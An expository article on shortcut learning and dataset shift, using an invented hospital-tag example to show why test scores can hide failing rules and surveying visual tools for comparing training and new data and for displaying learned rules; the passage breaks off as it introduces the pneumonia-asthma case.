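# Using visual inspection of models and data to find learned rules that fail beyond the test set

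## Why good test results can hide a rule that will fail

A machine-learning model is a program that people fit to examples instead of writing by hand. For example, given enough X-ray images, each with its diagnosis, a fitting procedure adjusts the model until it can produce a diagnosis for a new image. The regularity the model uses to do this is its learned rule. Anyone can read the rule in a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, but it is hard to read in a neural network, where it is encoded in a large number of numerical weights.

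Developers judge a model mostly by its score on examples that they kept out of the fitting. That score misleads when these examples share an accidental pattern with the training data and the model relies on it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of cows. If most of the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass, a model can label them correctly by detecting grass, but it will fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Grass is a spurious feature here because it goes with the label in the collected data but has no stable connection with it. A learned rule that relies on a spurious feature is called a shortcut.

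To look for shortcuts by eye, people plot the collected data next to new data, draw the model's rules on a screen, or produce heatmaps, which colour each part of an input by its importance for the prediction. They hope that someone who knows the subject will notice problems that don't show up in any score, such as a diagnosis based on a sticker in the corner of the film. How reasonable that hope is depends partly on the tools and the people, and partly on what the viewer's data contain, because some failures leave no trace in them.

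### Three sets of data and one hospital tag

Developers fit a model to training data, then score it on test data, which are labelled examples they held back. Application data are the inputs the model receives in use. These usually have no labels, at least at first, because the model is used to predict something not yet known, such as a hospital patient's diagnosis. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait for labels at 30 to 180 days for fraud detection and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

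Training and test data often come from randomly splitting a single collection, so any proportion that holds in the collection holds in both parts, apart from sampling noise. This makes the test a fair measure of performance on further data from the same source, and it exposes a model that has only memorised its training images. But it also means that accidental patterns in the collection appear in the test set.

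An invented example shows the harm that can do. Half the patients in it are ill. In the collected data, a small hospital tag appears on 90% of ill patients' images and 10% of healthy patients' images, perhaps because most of the ill patients came from one ward that tags its images. When the model is in use, the tag appears on 50% of images from each group. The images also show a real sign of the disease in 85% of ill patients and 15% of healthy patients, both in the collected data and in use.

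The tag rule, "ill if there is a tag", correctly classifies 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people, so it scores 90% on the test set. In use it scores 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The sign rule scores 85% both on the test set and in use. Choosing the model with the better test score therefore means choosing the tag rule and losing 35 percentage points of accuracy in use.

A bigger test set makes the problem worse. With 100 test images, the sign rule scores higher by chance about one time in eight, but with 1,000 it almost never does. Letting the model see both features doesn't help either. Where the tag and sign disagree in the collected data, the tag is right 61% of the time, so the most accurate rule using both is still to go by the tag.

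*A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) distinguishes perceived generalisation performance, which a developer infers from the test set, from true generalisation performance, which is how well the model does on the whole population of interest. Camacho points out that splitting a dataset makes the test data independent of the training data only with respect to the processing that follows the split. Both parts still share everything that happened while the data were being produced. The paper recommends choosing test data that mimic the application, so a model meant to work across laboratories needs test data from a different laboratory. By the same reasoning, a narrower test can be enough for a narrower application. If the model in the example were used only on the ward where the images came from, and the ward never changed its tagging habits, 90% would be the right figure.

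In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use the term "closed-world assumption" for treating training, test and run-time data as draws from one distribution. This assumption is about the world outside the dataset, so no calculation on the dataset alone can check it.

### Which rules a test can tell apart

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by how widely they work. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on the held-back test images, so an ordinary test catches them; the paper calls the features they use overfitting features. Shortcuts and the intended rule both pass this test, but only the intended rule also works on data that differ systematically from the training and test images.

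In a small demonstration, a simple neural network learned to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the experimenters varied the positions, its performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A test score on images of that kind can't show which of these rules a network has learned.

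The shortcut also depended on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors all over an image, could not have taken it. They concede that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging. The stars and moons example therefore shows that a network can get a good test score with a useless rule, but not how often this happens. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a real pneumonia classifier that could tell hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

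The tag rule passes the test like any shortcut, but it fits this scheme awkwardly because the intended rule passes with a lower score. A developer who believed that the right rule must score at least as high as any other would reject the intended rule.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes that situation from structural failure, in which a model must use a spurious feature to get the best score on data like the training data. Its example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they thought were cancerous, and their judgement may have rested on information absent from the image, so the best-scoring model had to use the ink. The hospital tag is another example of structural failure.

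In the other situation, which they call underspecification, many different rules score equally well on the test set. This happens in our example if the tag, like the sign, appears on 85% of ill patients' images and 15% of healthy patients' images. Both rules then score 85% on the test set, and combining them doesn't help, because when the tag and the sign disagree, the patient is ill half the time. Which rule the model learns may depend on something as arbitrary as its random starting weights. In use, the rule based on the sign still scores 85%, but the rule based on the tag scores 50%.

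To find out whether such ties occur in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing little besides the random seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 75.9% accuracy on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the original photographs did little to predict its rank on the pixelated ones.

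The medical evidence is thinner but closer to the hospital tag example. Ten models for diabetic eye disease differed only in how the last stage of training began. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 such images, against 3,712 in the standard set, so some extra spread would arise by chance, but the researchers tested for this and found the difference hard to explain by sample size (p = 0.007). They also plotted calibration (predicted probability against actual frequency) for two of the ten models. The two curves nearly coincided for the four camera types in the training data but diverged for the fifth, which could be plotted only with labeled images from that camera type.

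These imaging results show that equally good models behave differently, but they don't identify a feature that the worse models relied on. A language experiment in the same paper comes closer to identifying one. One hundred versions of the text model BERT, fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are, agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. Their ratings also linked occupations to gender, but the correlation between those links and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. So models with nearly the same test score can differ a good deal in how much they rely on a particular shortcut.

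When several rules score equally well on the test set, a developer can detect the tie by training several copies of the model and comparing their answers on unfamiliar inputs. This comparison can miss a shortcut that scores better than every other rule. If fifty copies trained on the original hospital data each found the best-scoring rule, they would all rely on the tag and agree perfectly.

### What can change between collection and use

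Here, x is an input and y is its label. P(x) describes how common each kind of input is, P(y) how common each label is, and P(y|x) how probable a label is for a given input. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution P(x, y) and distinguishes several kinds, following an earlier classification by Moreno-Torres and colleagues.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. They also list more mundane causes, such as a system that supplies Fahrenheit to a software module designed for Celsius. Covariate shift can still hurt a model's performance because most of the inputs may now be ones the model never handled well.

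Label shift means that the frequency of each class, P(y), changes while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that this assumption suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that in a pandemic, the same symptoms can indicate the disease with a higher probability than before.

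Suppose that only one patient in ten at the invented hospital is ill, with the tag still on 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. The share of images with a tag drops from 50% to 18%, which any histogram would show, and half the tagged patients are now healthy. Yet the tag rule still classifies 90% of all patients correctly, so a large change in a plot need not mean a drop in accuracy. Solozobov reports that when Eck and colleagues (2022) tested deployed supply-chain models for drift, every statistical test was highly significant, but none of the results mattered for operations.

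Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) that a new mix of ill and healthy patients does not explain. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives the example of "ground-glass" opacity on chest X-rays, which doctors would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia but after 2020 might label COVID-19 pneumonia. Definitions differ on whether P(x) can also change. That survey requires P(x) to stay fixed in problems where the input determines the label. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, allow it to change or stay fixed, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the literature often leaves such details unspecified. The wider definition is more useful here, and it includes the especially troublesome case where P(x) stays fixed.

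The hospital tag is an example of concept shift. Half the patients are ill both before and after the shift, but the probability of illness given a tag falls from 90% to 50%. The name is slightly misleading, since the disease has not changed, only the tagging.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

The joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), and unlabelled data are draws from P(x) alone. If only P(y|x) changes, the old and new inputs come from the same distribution, so any picture computed from them will look the same apart from sampling noise. Pictures of the model's outputs will also look the same, because a model that is no longer being trained gives the same output for the same input whatever the true label is. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the extreme case in which every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat. The photographs stay the same, so nobody can detect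 the change without labels.

Solozobov ran this on 1.37 million loans from the Lending Club credit dataset. Four monitors tracked the input features, the model's scores, its confidence and the entropy (spread) of its predictions. When Solozobov altered only the relation between features and repayment, all four showed exactly zero change in every time window. As Solozobov acknowledges, this confirms the algebra more than it reveals anything new, because the experiment changed only labels, which the monitors don't use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) concludes that comparing the distributions of feature attributions, the importance scores behind a heatmap, cannot reveal this kind of concept shift either.

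The same problem can arise in the hospital example. In the collected data, if tag and sign are independent within each class, 39% of all images have both, 39% have neither, 11% have only the tag and 11% have only the sign. At a new clinic, staff might add the tag after looking at the image, tagging 78% of images that show the sign and 22% of those that do not. The four shares would be the same as before. The sign rule would still score 85%, but the tag rule would drop from 90% to about 70%, and no plot of tags and signs in the unlabelled images could show that drop.

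### What a plot can show, and to whom

In the main example, a plot of tag against sign can do better. Separate histograms would miss the change, because the tag appears on 50% of images both in the collected data (half of 90% plus half of 10%) and in use, and the sign's distribution is also unchanged. In the collected data, the two features tend to appear together because both are associated with illness. In use, the tag is unrelated to either illness or the sign, so all four combinations become equally common. If tag and sign are independent within each class, the share of images with both falls from 39% to 25%. Two hundred unlabelled images would be plenty to show this.

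*Conformal Blindness* (2026) gives a more technical example of a flat histogram that hides a shift in the data. Its monitor converts each new case into a p-value based on how unusual the case is by some chosen measure, and reacts when the p-values are no longer spread evenly between 0 and 1. The paper constructs a large shift that is obvious in a plot of the raw data but leaves the histogram of p-values perfectly flat, so the monitor does not react. Combining the first measure with a second one that was sensitive to the averages that had moved revealed the shift. As with the tag, the summary left out information that was present in the data.

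A change in the joint plot is not enough to establish that the tag rule has failed. The table works out five situations for the invented hospital. In all five, the tag and the sign each appear on half the images.

| What happens in use | Images with both tag and sign | Tag rule right | Sign rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 39% | 90% | 85% |
| Staff add tags according to the sign | 39% | 70% | 85% |
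| The tag loses its connection with illness (main example) | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| The sign loses its connection with illness | 25% | 90% | 50% |
| Covariate shift: each combination of tag and sign keeps its old probability of illness | 25% | 80% | 68% |

The last three rows have identical unlabelled data, with the same share of every combination, yet the tag rule is worthless in one row and works as well as before in another. The plot does rule out some explanations. Pure label shift, for example, would leave tag and sign disagreeing in 22% of images, however many patients were ill. The plot cannot show which of the remaining explanations is correct.

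Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that perfect knowledge of the labelled data and the new inputs is enough to determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data if and only if further assumptions determine a single P(y|x) there. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided the new inputs stay within the range of the old, and label shift is another. The two can imply different accuracies for the same data, and we can't tell from the data which one applies.

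Estimates of accuracy from unlabelled data therefore always depend on an assumption, even when nobody states it. A common estimate averages the model's own confidence. For a model whose probabilities were accurate on the collected hospital data, that average would fall from 90% to 80% in use. The drop is a real warning, but 80% is the table's figure for covariate shift, and the true accuracy in the main example is 50%. Garg and colleagues propose a better method, which predicts accuracy from the share of cases above a confidence threshold. In their experiments it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but they note that it must also fail on some kinds of shift. A few labelled images from use can show whether the tag is still predictive, which none of these estimates can do. On thirty such images, the tag rule would get about fifteen right if the tag had become worthless and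 about twenty-seven if it had not.

The plot of tag against sign reveals the problem only if somebody thinks to draw it. Image files have no column headed "tag", so someone must have noticed the tag, thought it might matter, and recorded whether it was present in every image in both datasets. That person must also suspect that the problem lies in what the tag occurs with, since it can't be seen in the tag's frequency, and must plot the tag against a feature that is itself connected with illness. A plot against the day of the week, which has nothing to do with illness, would have shown no change. Thirty recorded features give 435 pairs to look through, and a viewer who had never thought to record the tag could look through all of them without finding the problem.

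## Tools that compare training, test and new data by eye

Researchers have built tools that partly automate the search through plots. Some rank features by how much they have changed. Others project hundreds of features onto a two-dimensional map or arrange the data by month. All of these tools save effort by leaving something out, and an analyst who doesn't know what is missing can mistake a plot that shows no change for evidence that the data hasn't changed.

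### From single features to pairs

The simplest comparison is one histogram per feature, with the training data in one colour and the new data in another. It shows covariate shift when a feature's own distribution changes, for example when the patients get older. It also shows most label shifts, because when a disease becomes rarer, so do its symptoms. It can't show a change in how two features occur together, such as the one at the invented hospital, or a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

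With dozens of features, an analyst needs to know which histogram to open first. *DataShiftExplorer* (Schneider, Keim and El-Assady, 2020) ranks the features by the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. This is the largest gap, over all values of a feature, between the share of training records at or below a value and the same share of new records. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Beside the ranking, the tool draws a row of dots for each feature, one dot per range of values. Blue dots mark ranges that are more common in the new data, red dots mark ranges that were more common in training, and bigger dots mean bigger differences.

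In the invented hospital, the tag and the sign both have a KS statistic of zero apart from sampling noise, so the ranking would put them at the bottom. The tool's second layer can still reveal the change. It replaces each value by its range, then draws every record as a line through its ranges on all the features, with thicker lines for combinations that many records share. Clicking on the dot for "tag present" shows only the lines of tagged images. In the training data, 78% of those lines would pass through "sign present", compared with only 50% in the new data.

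The lines get crowded quickly. Eight features with five ranges each allow 390,625 combinations, so most records may have a unique combination. A filter that removes lines representing few records makes the plot legible but also hides any rare combination that has just appeared. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They also note that the number of ranges can change the plot considerably, and that their prototype doesn't let users choose it.

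All the paper's examples use synthetic data, such as a set with eight features and two classes, and its stated main limitation is the lack of user studies. The examples therefore show that the display can show a shift when its makers control how the data are generated, but they don't test whether someone unfamiliar with the data would click on the right dot.

### Flattening many features into a map

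For images and text, a neural network usually turns each item into hundreds of unnamed numbers. Analysts then project these numbers onto two dimensions and colour each point by the dataset it came from.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the records spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. A plot of the first two components shows shifts along those directions but hides shifts along the others, even important ones. Jin, Carrasco-Revilla and Chen (2024), in *iGAiVA*, plotted messages to an IT help desk and found that the fourteenth component, with only 0.74% of the total variation, separated messages that a model classified fairly well from messages it mostly got wrong.

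t-SNE and UMAP, the two most popular alternatives, try to keep neighbours together. t-SNE converts the distances between records into probabilities of being neighbours, then moves points around the page until the probabilities computed from the page match the original ones as well as possible. UMAP does something similar with a network of nearest neighbours. Since both methods care mostly about close neighbours, the distance between two islands of points on the page means very little.

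*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that people commonly read distances from projections, even those that don't preserve them. It also found that many people use PCA to look for clusters, though it considers t-SNE and UMAP better suited to that task. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives reasons not to trust even these two much. It cites Yang and colleagues, who collected real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to represent even after reasonable tuning, and Chari and Pachter, who found in 2023 that both methods often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters in single-cell genetic data.

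A map of two datasets can exaggerate or hide the differences between them. Suppose a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter. If this change is larger than the usual distance between near neighbours, each new image's nearest neighbours are other new images, and t-SNE draws two separate clusters. The map would look much the same if the new patients all had a different disease. An analyst can also create a false difference by projecting the two datasets in separate runs, because even the same data can land in a different arrangement when the random starting positions change.

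A map can also hide a real separation between datasets. For example, if one of 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, shifts by 2 in the new data, a histogram of that feature would show the shift clearly. But the average squared distance between a training record and a new one rises only from 200 to 204, so most records keep neighbours from both datasets and the colours stay mixed. A map could hide a small hospital tag in the same way.

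As simple precautions, the analyst can project both datasets together, repeat the projection with other settings and random starts, and check any isolated cluster against the original features. The analyst can also count neighbours in the full feature space instead of relying on the plot. If the datasets are equally large and there is no shift, about half of each record's nearest neighbours should come from the other dataset. None of these checks can recover information that the network dropped when it turned the image into numbers.

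### Putting the images on the map

An analyst has to look at the images to know what an isolated cluster in a scatter plot contains. In *OoDAnalyzer*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) wanted to see the images partly because a model had puzzled them for several weeks. It had learned from light-coloured cats and dark-coloured dogs, and it failed on white dogs and black cats. They found the cause only after making t-SNE plots and comparing training and test images side by side.

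One tool starts from a t-SNE map and assigns each point to a cell of a regular grid, so that image thumbnails don't overlap, while keeping the total movement of the points nearly as small as possible. Thirty simple classifiers also score every image, and darker cells mark the images on which their averaged prediction is most uncertain. The analyst can view the training and test grids side by side, or put both sets in one grid to see which training images lie around a suspicious test image.

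In the main case study, a machine-learning expert examined a model that sorted photographs into cats, dogs, rabbits, tigers and wolves. He noticed four groups of errors in the grid: cats and dogs with unusual colours, cartoon animals with long ears that the model took for rabbits, huskies that it took for wolves, and striped tabby cats that it took for tigers. The training set had few or no images of these kinds. The team added them group by group:

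| Images added to the training set | Accuracy on the test set afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 79.56% |
| 44 dark cats and 48 light dogs | 84.01% |
| 51 cartoon images | 85.58% |
| 400 huskies | 88.23% |
| 400 tabby cats | 89.12% |

The first row of additions is the most convincing. Those 92 photographs enlarged the training set by only 1.5%, and 92 random photographs would be very unlikely to raise accuracy by more than four points, although Chen and colleagues report no such comparison. The later steps are less clear because they added far more images. All the scores also come from the test set that the expert inspected when deciding what to add, so they show that the additions repaired the errors he saw but are not an unbiased estimate of accuracy on further photographs.

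A follow-up case was easier than it looks because the model had no leopard category. The team enlarged the test set to 19,413 images, including 1,000 leopards, and accuracy fell to 84.21%. The model was bound to get every leopard wrong, so accuracy would have dropped to about 84.5% even if the model had done as well as before on the other animals. A second expert found the leopards among the tigers, and accuracy rose to 89.71% after 400 leopards were added to the training set.

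In the medical case, which needed more expertise, two eye doctors looked at 8,960 training and 1,920 test scans of retinas that a model had to sort by whether they showed swelling. One doctor found a group of test scans with fluid-filled cavities but no obvious thickening, and saw no similar scans among the neighbouring training data. He collected 57 such scans, which the team expanded to 640 by altering copies, and accuracy rose from 90.47% to 93.02%. In another group, the errors had no common pattern. The other doctor checked the nearest training scans and found that 3 of 16 had the wrong label, so the problem in that group was wrong labels rather than missing data.

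Someone looking at images like these can supply the missing labels, for example by recognising a dog, which is an advantage over any calculation on unlabelled data. A doctor can often do the same with a scan, but nobody can see from a loan application whether the applicant will repay.

How much the viewer finds still depends on the layout. *Cluster-Aware Grid Layout* (2023) describes an author of OoDAnalyzer re-examining the animal photographs in a different grid. The training set now had 7,270 images, which is the original set plus the additions in the table. He found more groups of poorly covered test images, which the old layout had scattered among several categories. He knew the data well by then, so the new layout may not be the only reason he found them.

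### When a guided repair is hard to tell from noise

*Improving Machine Learning Models Through Enrichment of Training Data* (Jin, 2025) presents iGAiVA as a response to models that get worse because the data they are used on differ from the data they were developed with. Help desks are a good example, since organisations keep adding and merging categories. Jin and colleagues held back a random fifth of their 39,100 messages, which fell into 15 categories, for testing. Their experiments therefore concern gaps within one collection, and they report no scores on messages that arrived later.

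The analyst starts with a t-SNE map of all the messages and looks for categories that are scattered or mixed with others. The map only hints at problems, since the model recognised 94% and 89% of the messages in two categories that looked bad on it. The analyst then plots pairs of PCA components for one category, with correctly classified test messages in blue and errors in red, and adds a smooth background colour that estimates the error rate between the points. Word clouds for the low-error and high-error regions help explain what the messages in each have in common. Finally, a language model writes new training messages that imitate the training examples in the high-error region.

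The model did worst on humanitarian aid for Ukraine, recognising 8 of the category's 45 test messages. After the team added 525 synthetic messages aimed at the bad region, it recognised 14. When they chose the examples at random instead, it recognised 11, but that run added only 250 messages. The difference between the two runs is only three test messages, and it could come from the number of messages added as well as from how the examples were chosen.

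Other results in the same paper suggest that a difference of three messages could easily be due to chance. A different batch of 525 synthetic messages for this category raised the count only from 8 to 9. The count rose to 15, more than the targeted repair achieved, when the team added 110 messages about errors in a programming language and nothing new about Ukraine. Repeating each training run with several random seeds would have shown how much of this variation was due to chance.

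A tool's makers can demonstrate that its display makes some shift visible and that at least one person drew a useful conclusion from it. If the repair then works on fresh data, that also supports the diagnosis in that case. These demonstrations don't measure how often users succeed, because the makers choose the cases and are often present. Chen and colleagues, for instance, operated the software while their collaborators, who had helped define what it should do, told them where to look. They also rarely show that the display was necessary, since the expert might have spotted the huskies just as fast in a plain list of misclassified dogs.

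### Maps across months and hospitals

Comparing one old dataset with one new one doesn't show when the data changed, or whether the change recurs every winter. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python library that splits the data into batches, for example by month or by hospital, and compares every batch with every other.

For a single feature, dashi estimates the distribution in each batch and draws it as a column of coloured cells. Months run from left to right, the feature's values run from bottom to top, and colour shows how common each value was. A stable feature produces horizontal bands. A sudden change breaks the bands at one date, and a slow trend bends them. The source map shows the feature's distribution at each hospital as a separate curve.

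To handle many features at once, dashi first reduces them to at most three combined dimensions. It uses PCA or a similar method for numerical data, and corresponding methods for categorical and mixed data. It then uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every record and adds the bumps up, to estimate how densely each batch fills the reduced space. The map displays the density along each combined dimension. Fernández-Narro and colleagues accept that three dimensions can lose information, but they prefer a picture that people can read.

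This step can reveal changes in how features occur together that aren't visible in any single feature. For the hospital tag and the sign, one PCA component effectively counts how many of the two an image has. The share of images with exactly one rises from 22% to 50%, so the map of that component would change visibly even though the separate maps of the tag and the sign would not. But with a hundred other features in the table, this component might not be among the top three.

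To compare whole batches, dashi uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q), it is the square root of

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over the first distribution of the logarithm of the ratio between the two. With base-2 logarithms the distance runs from 0 for identical batches to 1 for batches with nothing in common. The collected and later images in the hospital example are 0 apart on the tag alone, 0 on the sign alone, and about 0.25 on the two together.

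The library then plots the batches as points in two or three dimensions so that the gaps between points match these distances as closely as possible. A line connects consecutive months. An abrupt change appears as a jump, and seasons appear as a loop or as separate groups of warm and cold months. For hospitals, one number measures how far apart they all are, and another measures how far each one is from the rest. A hospital far from the rest has different data, but the analyst can't tell from the distance whether a model will fail there.

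If the data has labels, dashi can also draw a separate map for each class, and it can train a model on each batch and test it on all the others. Its developers planted an error in a simulated set of 96,000 pregnancy records, so that diabetes diagnoses were recorded inconsistently for the first two years. The map for women with a recorded diagnosis showed many with low blood sugar in that period, and this pattern faded in late 2022 and early 2023, when the simulated corrections took effect. The developers also used the case in a workshop with 25 participants, where they collected suggestions for the software but did not report any measure of what the participants could find with it.

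The two other cases use real data. In Mexican COVID-19 records, two types of health institution appeared far from the rest on the map. The developers then tested how well models transfer, but left out institutions with very few patients or very lopsided test results. From their description, this seems to exclude both outliers, so the case doesn't show whether distance on the map predicts failure.

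The largest case covers 2,574,230 emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain from 2014 to 2025. The maps showed two breaks, which went with opposite changes in performance. The first came at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and storage system. Models trained only on the earliest data did worst on the other years. The second came in March 2020, and Fernández-Narro and colleagues have not confirmed its cause. Models performed unusually well on calls from 2020, whichever years they were trained on. The researchers suspect that the lockdown reduced the variety of emergencies and made the remaining calls easier to classify.

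### Hiding the real plot among nineteen others

Anyone who looks through enough plots will find a striking one. Jin and colleagues used 20 PCA components, which form 190 pairs, and on average looked at ten or more plots before each batch of synthetic messages. Some of those plots would have had red corners by chance.

*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Andreas Buja, Dianne Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposes a way to test such impressions that works like a police lineup. The analyst hides the real plot among 19 others, generated on the assumption that there is no difference, and asks someone who hasn't seen the data to pick the odd one out. If there is no difference, the viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/20.

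To compare two datasets, the analyst can make the 19 plots by shuffling:

1. Pool the records, for example 200 collected images and 200 new ones, and project them together once.
2. Draw the real plot, with each point coloured by its dataset.
3. Leave the points where they are, hand out the 200 "collected" and 200 "new" labels at random, and draw the plot again.
4. Repeat the shuffle until there are 19 such plots, then insert the real one at a random position.

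For the hospital images, the plot could show the share of images in each dataset with both the tag and the sign. In the real plot, the shares are 39% and 25%, a gap of 14 points. In the shuffled plots, the gap would typically be three or four points and seldom exceed nine, so the real plot should be easy to spot.

All 20 plots in the lineup show the same clusters with the same distortions and differ only in their colours, so a viewer can't pick the real plot just because t-SNE has invented some clusters. But the lineup can't reveal a difference that the projection has hidden, and a difference that viewers do spot may be harmless, such as one caused by a slightly brighter scanner.

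If three viewers choose independently, the probability that they all pick the real plot by chance is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1/8,000. However, independence is hard to achieve. Three people who judge oddity the same way and look at the same 20 plots will all choose the same one, so the probability stays at 1/20. Giving each of them a fresh set of 19 shuffles lowers it only to 1/58, because they would all pick the real plot whenever it looked odder than all 57 shuffled ones.

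The shuffling must also match how the data were collected. If one patient contributed ten scans, the analyst should shuffle patients rather than scans. Otherwise the real plot can stand out merely because each patient's scans cluster together. An analyst who picked the most striking of 190 plots must also pick the most striking plot from each shuffled dataset, because comparing the selected plot with 19 arbitrary ones could easily make a chance pattern look significant.

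### Tests and coverage estimates

A numerical two-sample test uses a formula instead of a viewer. It measures the difference between two datasets and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, often by the same shuffling. A computer can run thousands of these tests overnight with a known false alarm rate, which no panel of viewers could match. But a test detects only the kind of difference it measures, whereas a viewer may notice and describe a difference nobody thought to look for. Tests also become very sensitive on large datasets. With a million records in each dataset, a KS gap of only 0.2 percentage points is significant at the 5% level.

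Fernández-Narro and colleagues argue that monitoring products such as Evidently AI, which test one column at a time, have difficulty detecting joint changes. The hospital tag example supports this. But a numerical test can also consider columns together, for example by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones and checking whether it beats guessing on records it hasn't seen. For the hospital images, the best such rule is "old if tag and sign agree, new if they don't". It is right for 78% of the old images and 50% of the new ones, or 64% overall. On 100 held-back images of each kind, it would get about 128 of the 200 right, while guessing would get 100, give or take about 7. It helps if the classifier can take account of combinations, because the best cut-off on a weighted sum of tag and sign would be right only 57% of the time.

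This kind of test is usually a better first check on recorded features than scrolling through plots. Plots become useful once the test finds a difference, because someone still has to work out what changed and whether the model depends on it.

A model can also be weak where nothing has shifted, simply because it saw few examples of some situations. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a number for this risk. They divide all possible inputs into states, such as combinations of activity, sensor position and movement intensity for a fitness tracker. The blind-spot mass is the total probability, in use, of the states with fewer than τ examples in the sample:

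B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with N(x) < τ,

where P(x) is the probability of state x in use and N(x) is its number of examples.

For τ = 1, this is the probability that the next input belongs to an unrecorded state. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is roughly the number of states seen exactly once divided by the sample size. If 100 of 1,000 records are in states seen only once, about one new record in ten should be in an unseen state. For their own results, however, Pal and colleagues use the observed frequencies as the probabilities, which gives unseen states a probability of zero.

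Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5 both for movement data from wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions, and they take the agreement as a sign that the problem is general. But the figure depends heavily on how finely one divides the states. For the admissions, the states were diagnosis codes, and only about 14 of the 275 admissions had a code that at least five admissions shared. Broader codes would have lowered the figure. On another movement dataset, it rose as they refined 14 states into 44 and then 78. The figure is therefore most useful for comparing states within one fixed scheme, to decide where to collect more data.

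The calculation also assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as the data in use, so it can't detect a shift. If unlabelled application data are available, the analyst can drop that assumption and count how many new records fall into states with few training examples. Even this count would not reveal the problem with the hospital tag, because the rarest combination of tag and sign has about 110 examples among 1,000 training images, so no new image falls into a state with few examples.

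## Tools that display the rules a model has learned

A doctor can be suspicious of a rule about a hospital tag without any data from deployment. If the model is a decision tree fitted to a table of recorded features, one of its splits will test whether the image has a tag, and anyone who reads the tree can see that the diagnosis depends on it. Expert knowledge can then replace the missing deployment labels. This works only if people can write down or draw the model's rules, and if the rules that look wrong to an expert are the ones that will fail.

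### From one tree to thousands of rules

Each path through a decision tree, from the first question to a final answer, is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this". A rule list puts such rules in order and uses the first one whose conditions fit a case to make the prediction. Tree ensembles combine many trees. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines their predictions by voting. In gradient-boosted trees, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Ensembles usually predict better than a single tree, but they can contain tens of thousands of rules.

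A generalised additive model has no if-then rules. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature. For a patient's probability of death p, the sum is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + selected pair terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of death, and β₀ is a constant. Each f is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each pair term is a surface for two features that matter in combination. A contribution of zero leaves the odds unchanged, while −0.69 halves them, which lowers a risk of 10% to about 5%. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), which uses small neural networks to fit the curves, points out that the plots show exactly how the model makes its predictions, so a doctor can inspect the model itself rather than an approximation of it.

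### Why test data would confirm the asthma rule

In the best-known example, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted an additive model with pair terms to the records of pneumonia patients. About 10% of such patients die. According to Caruana (2017), a risk model was meant to help hospitals decide which patients to admit as high-risk and which to send home with antibiotics as low-risk.

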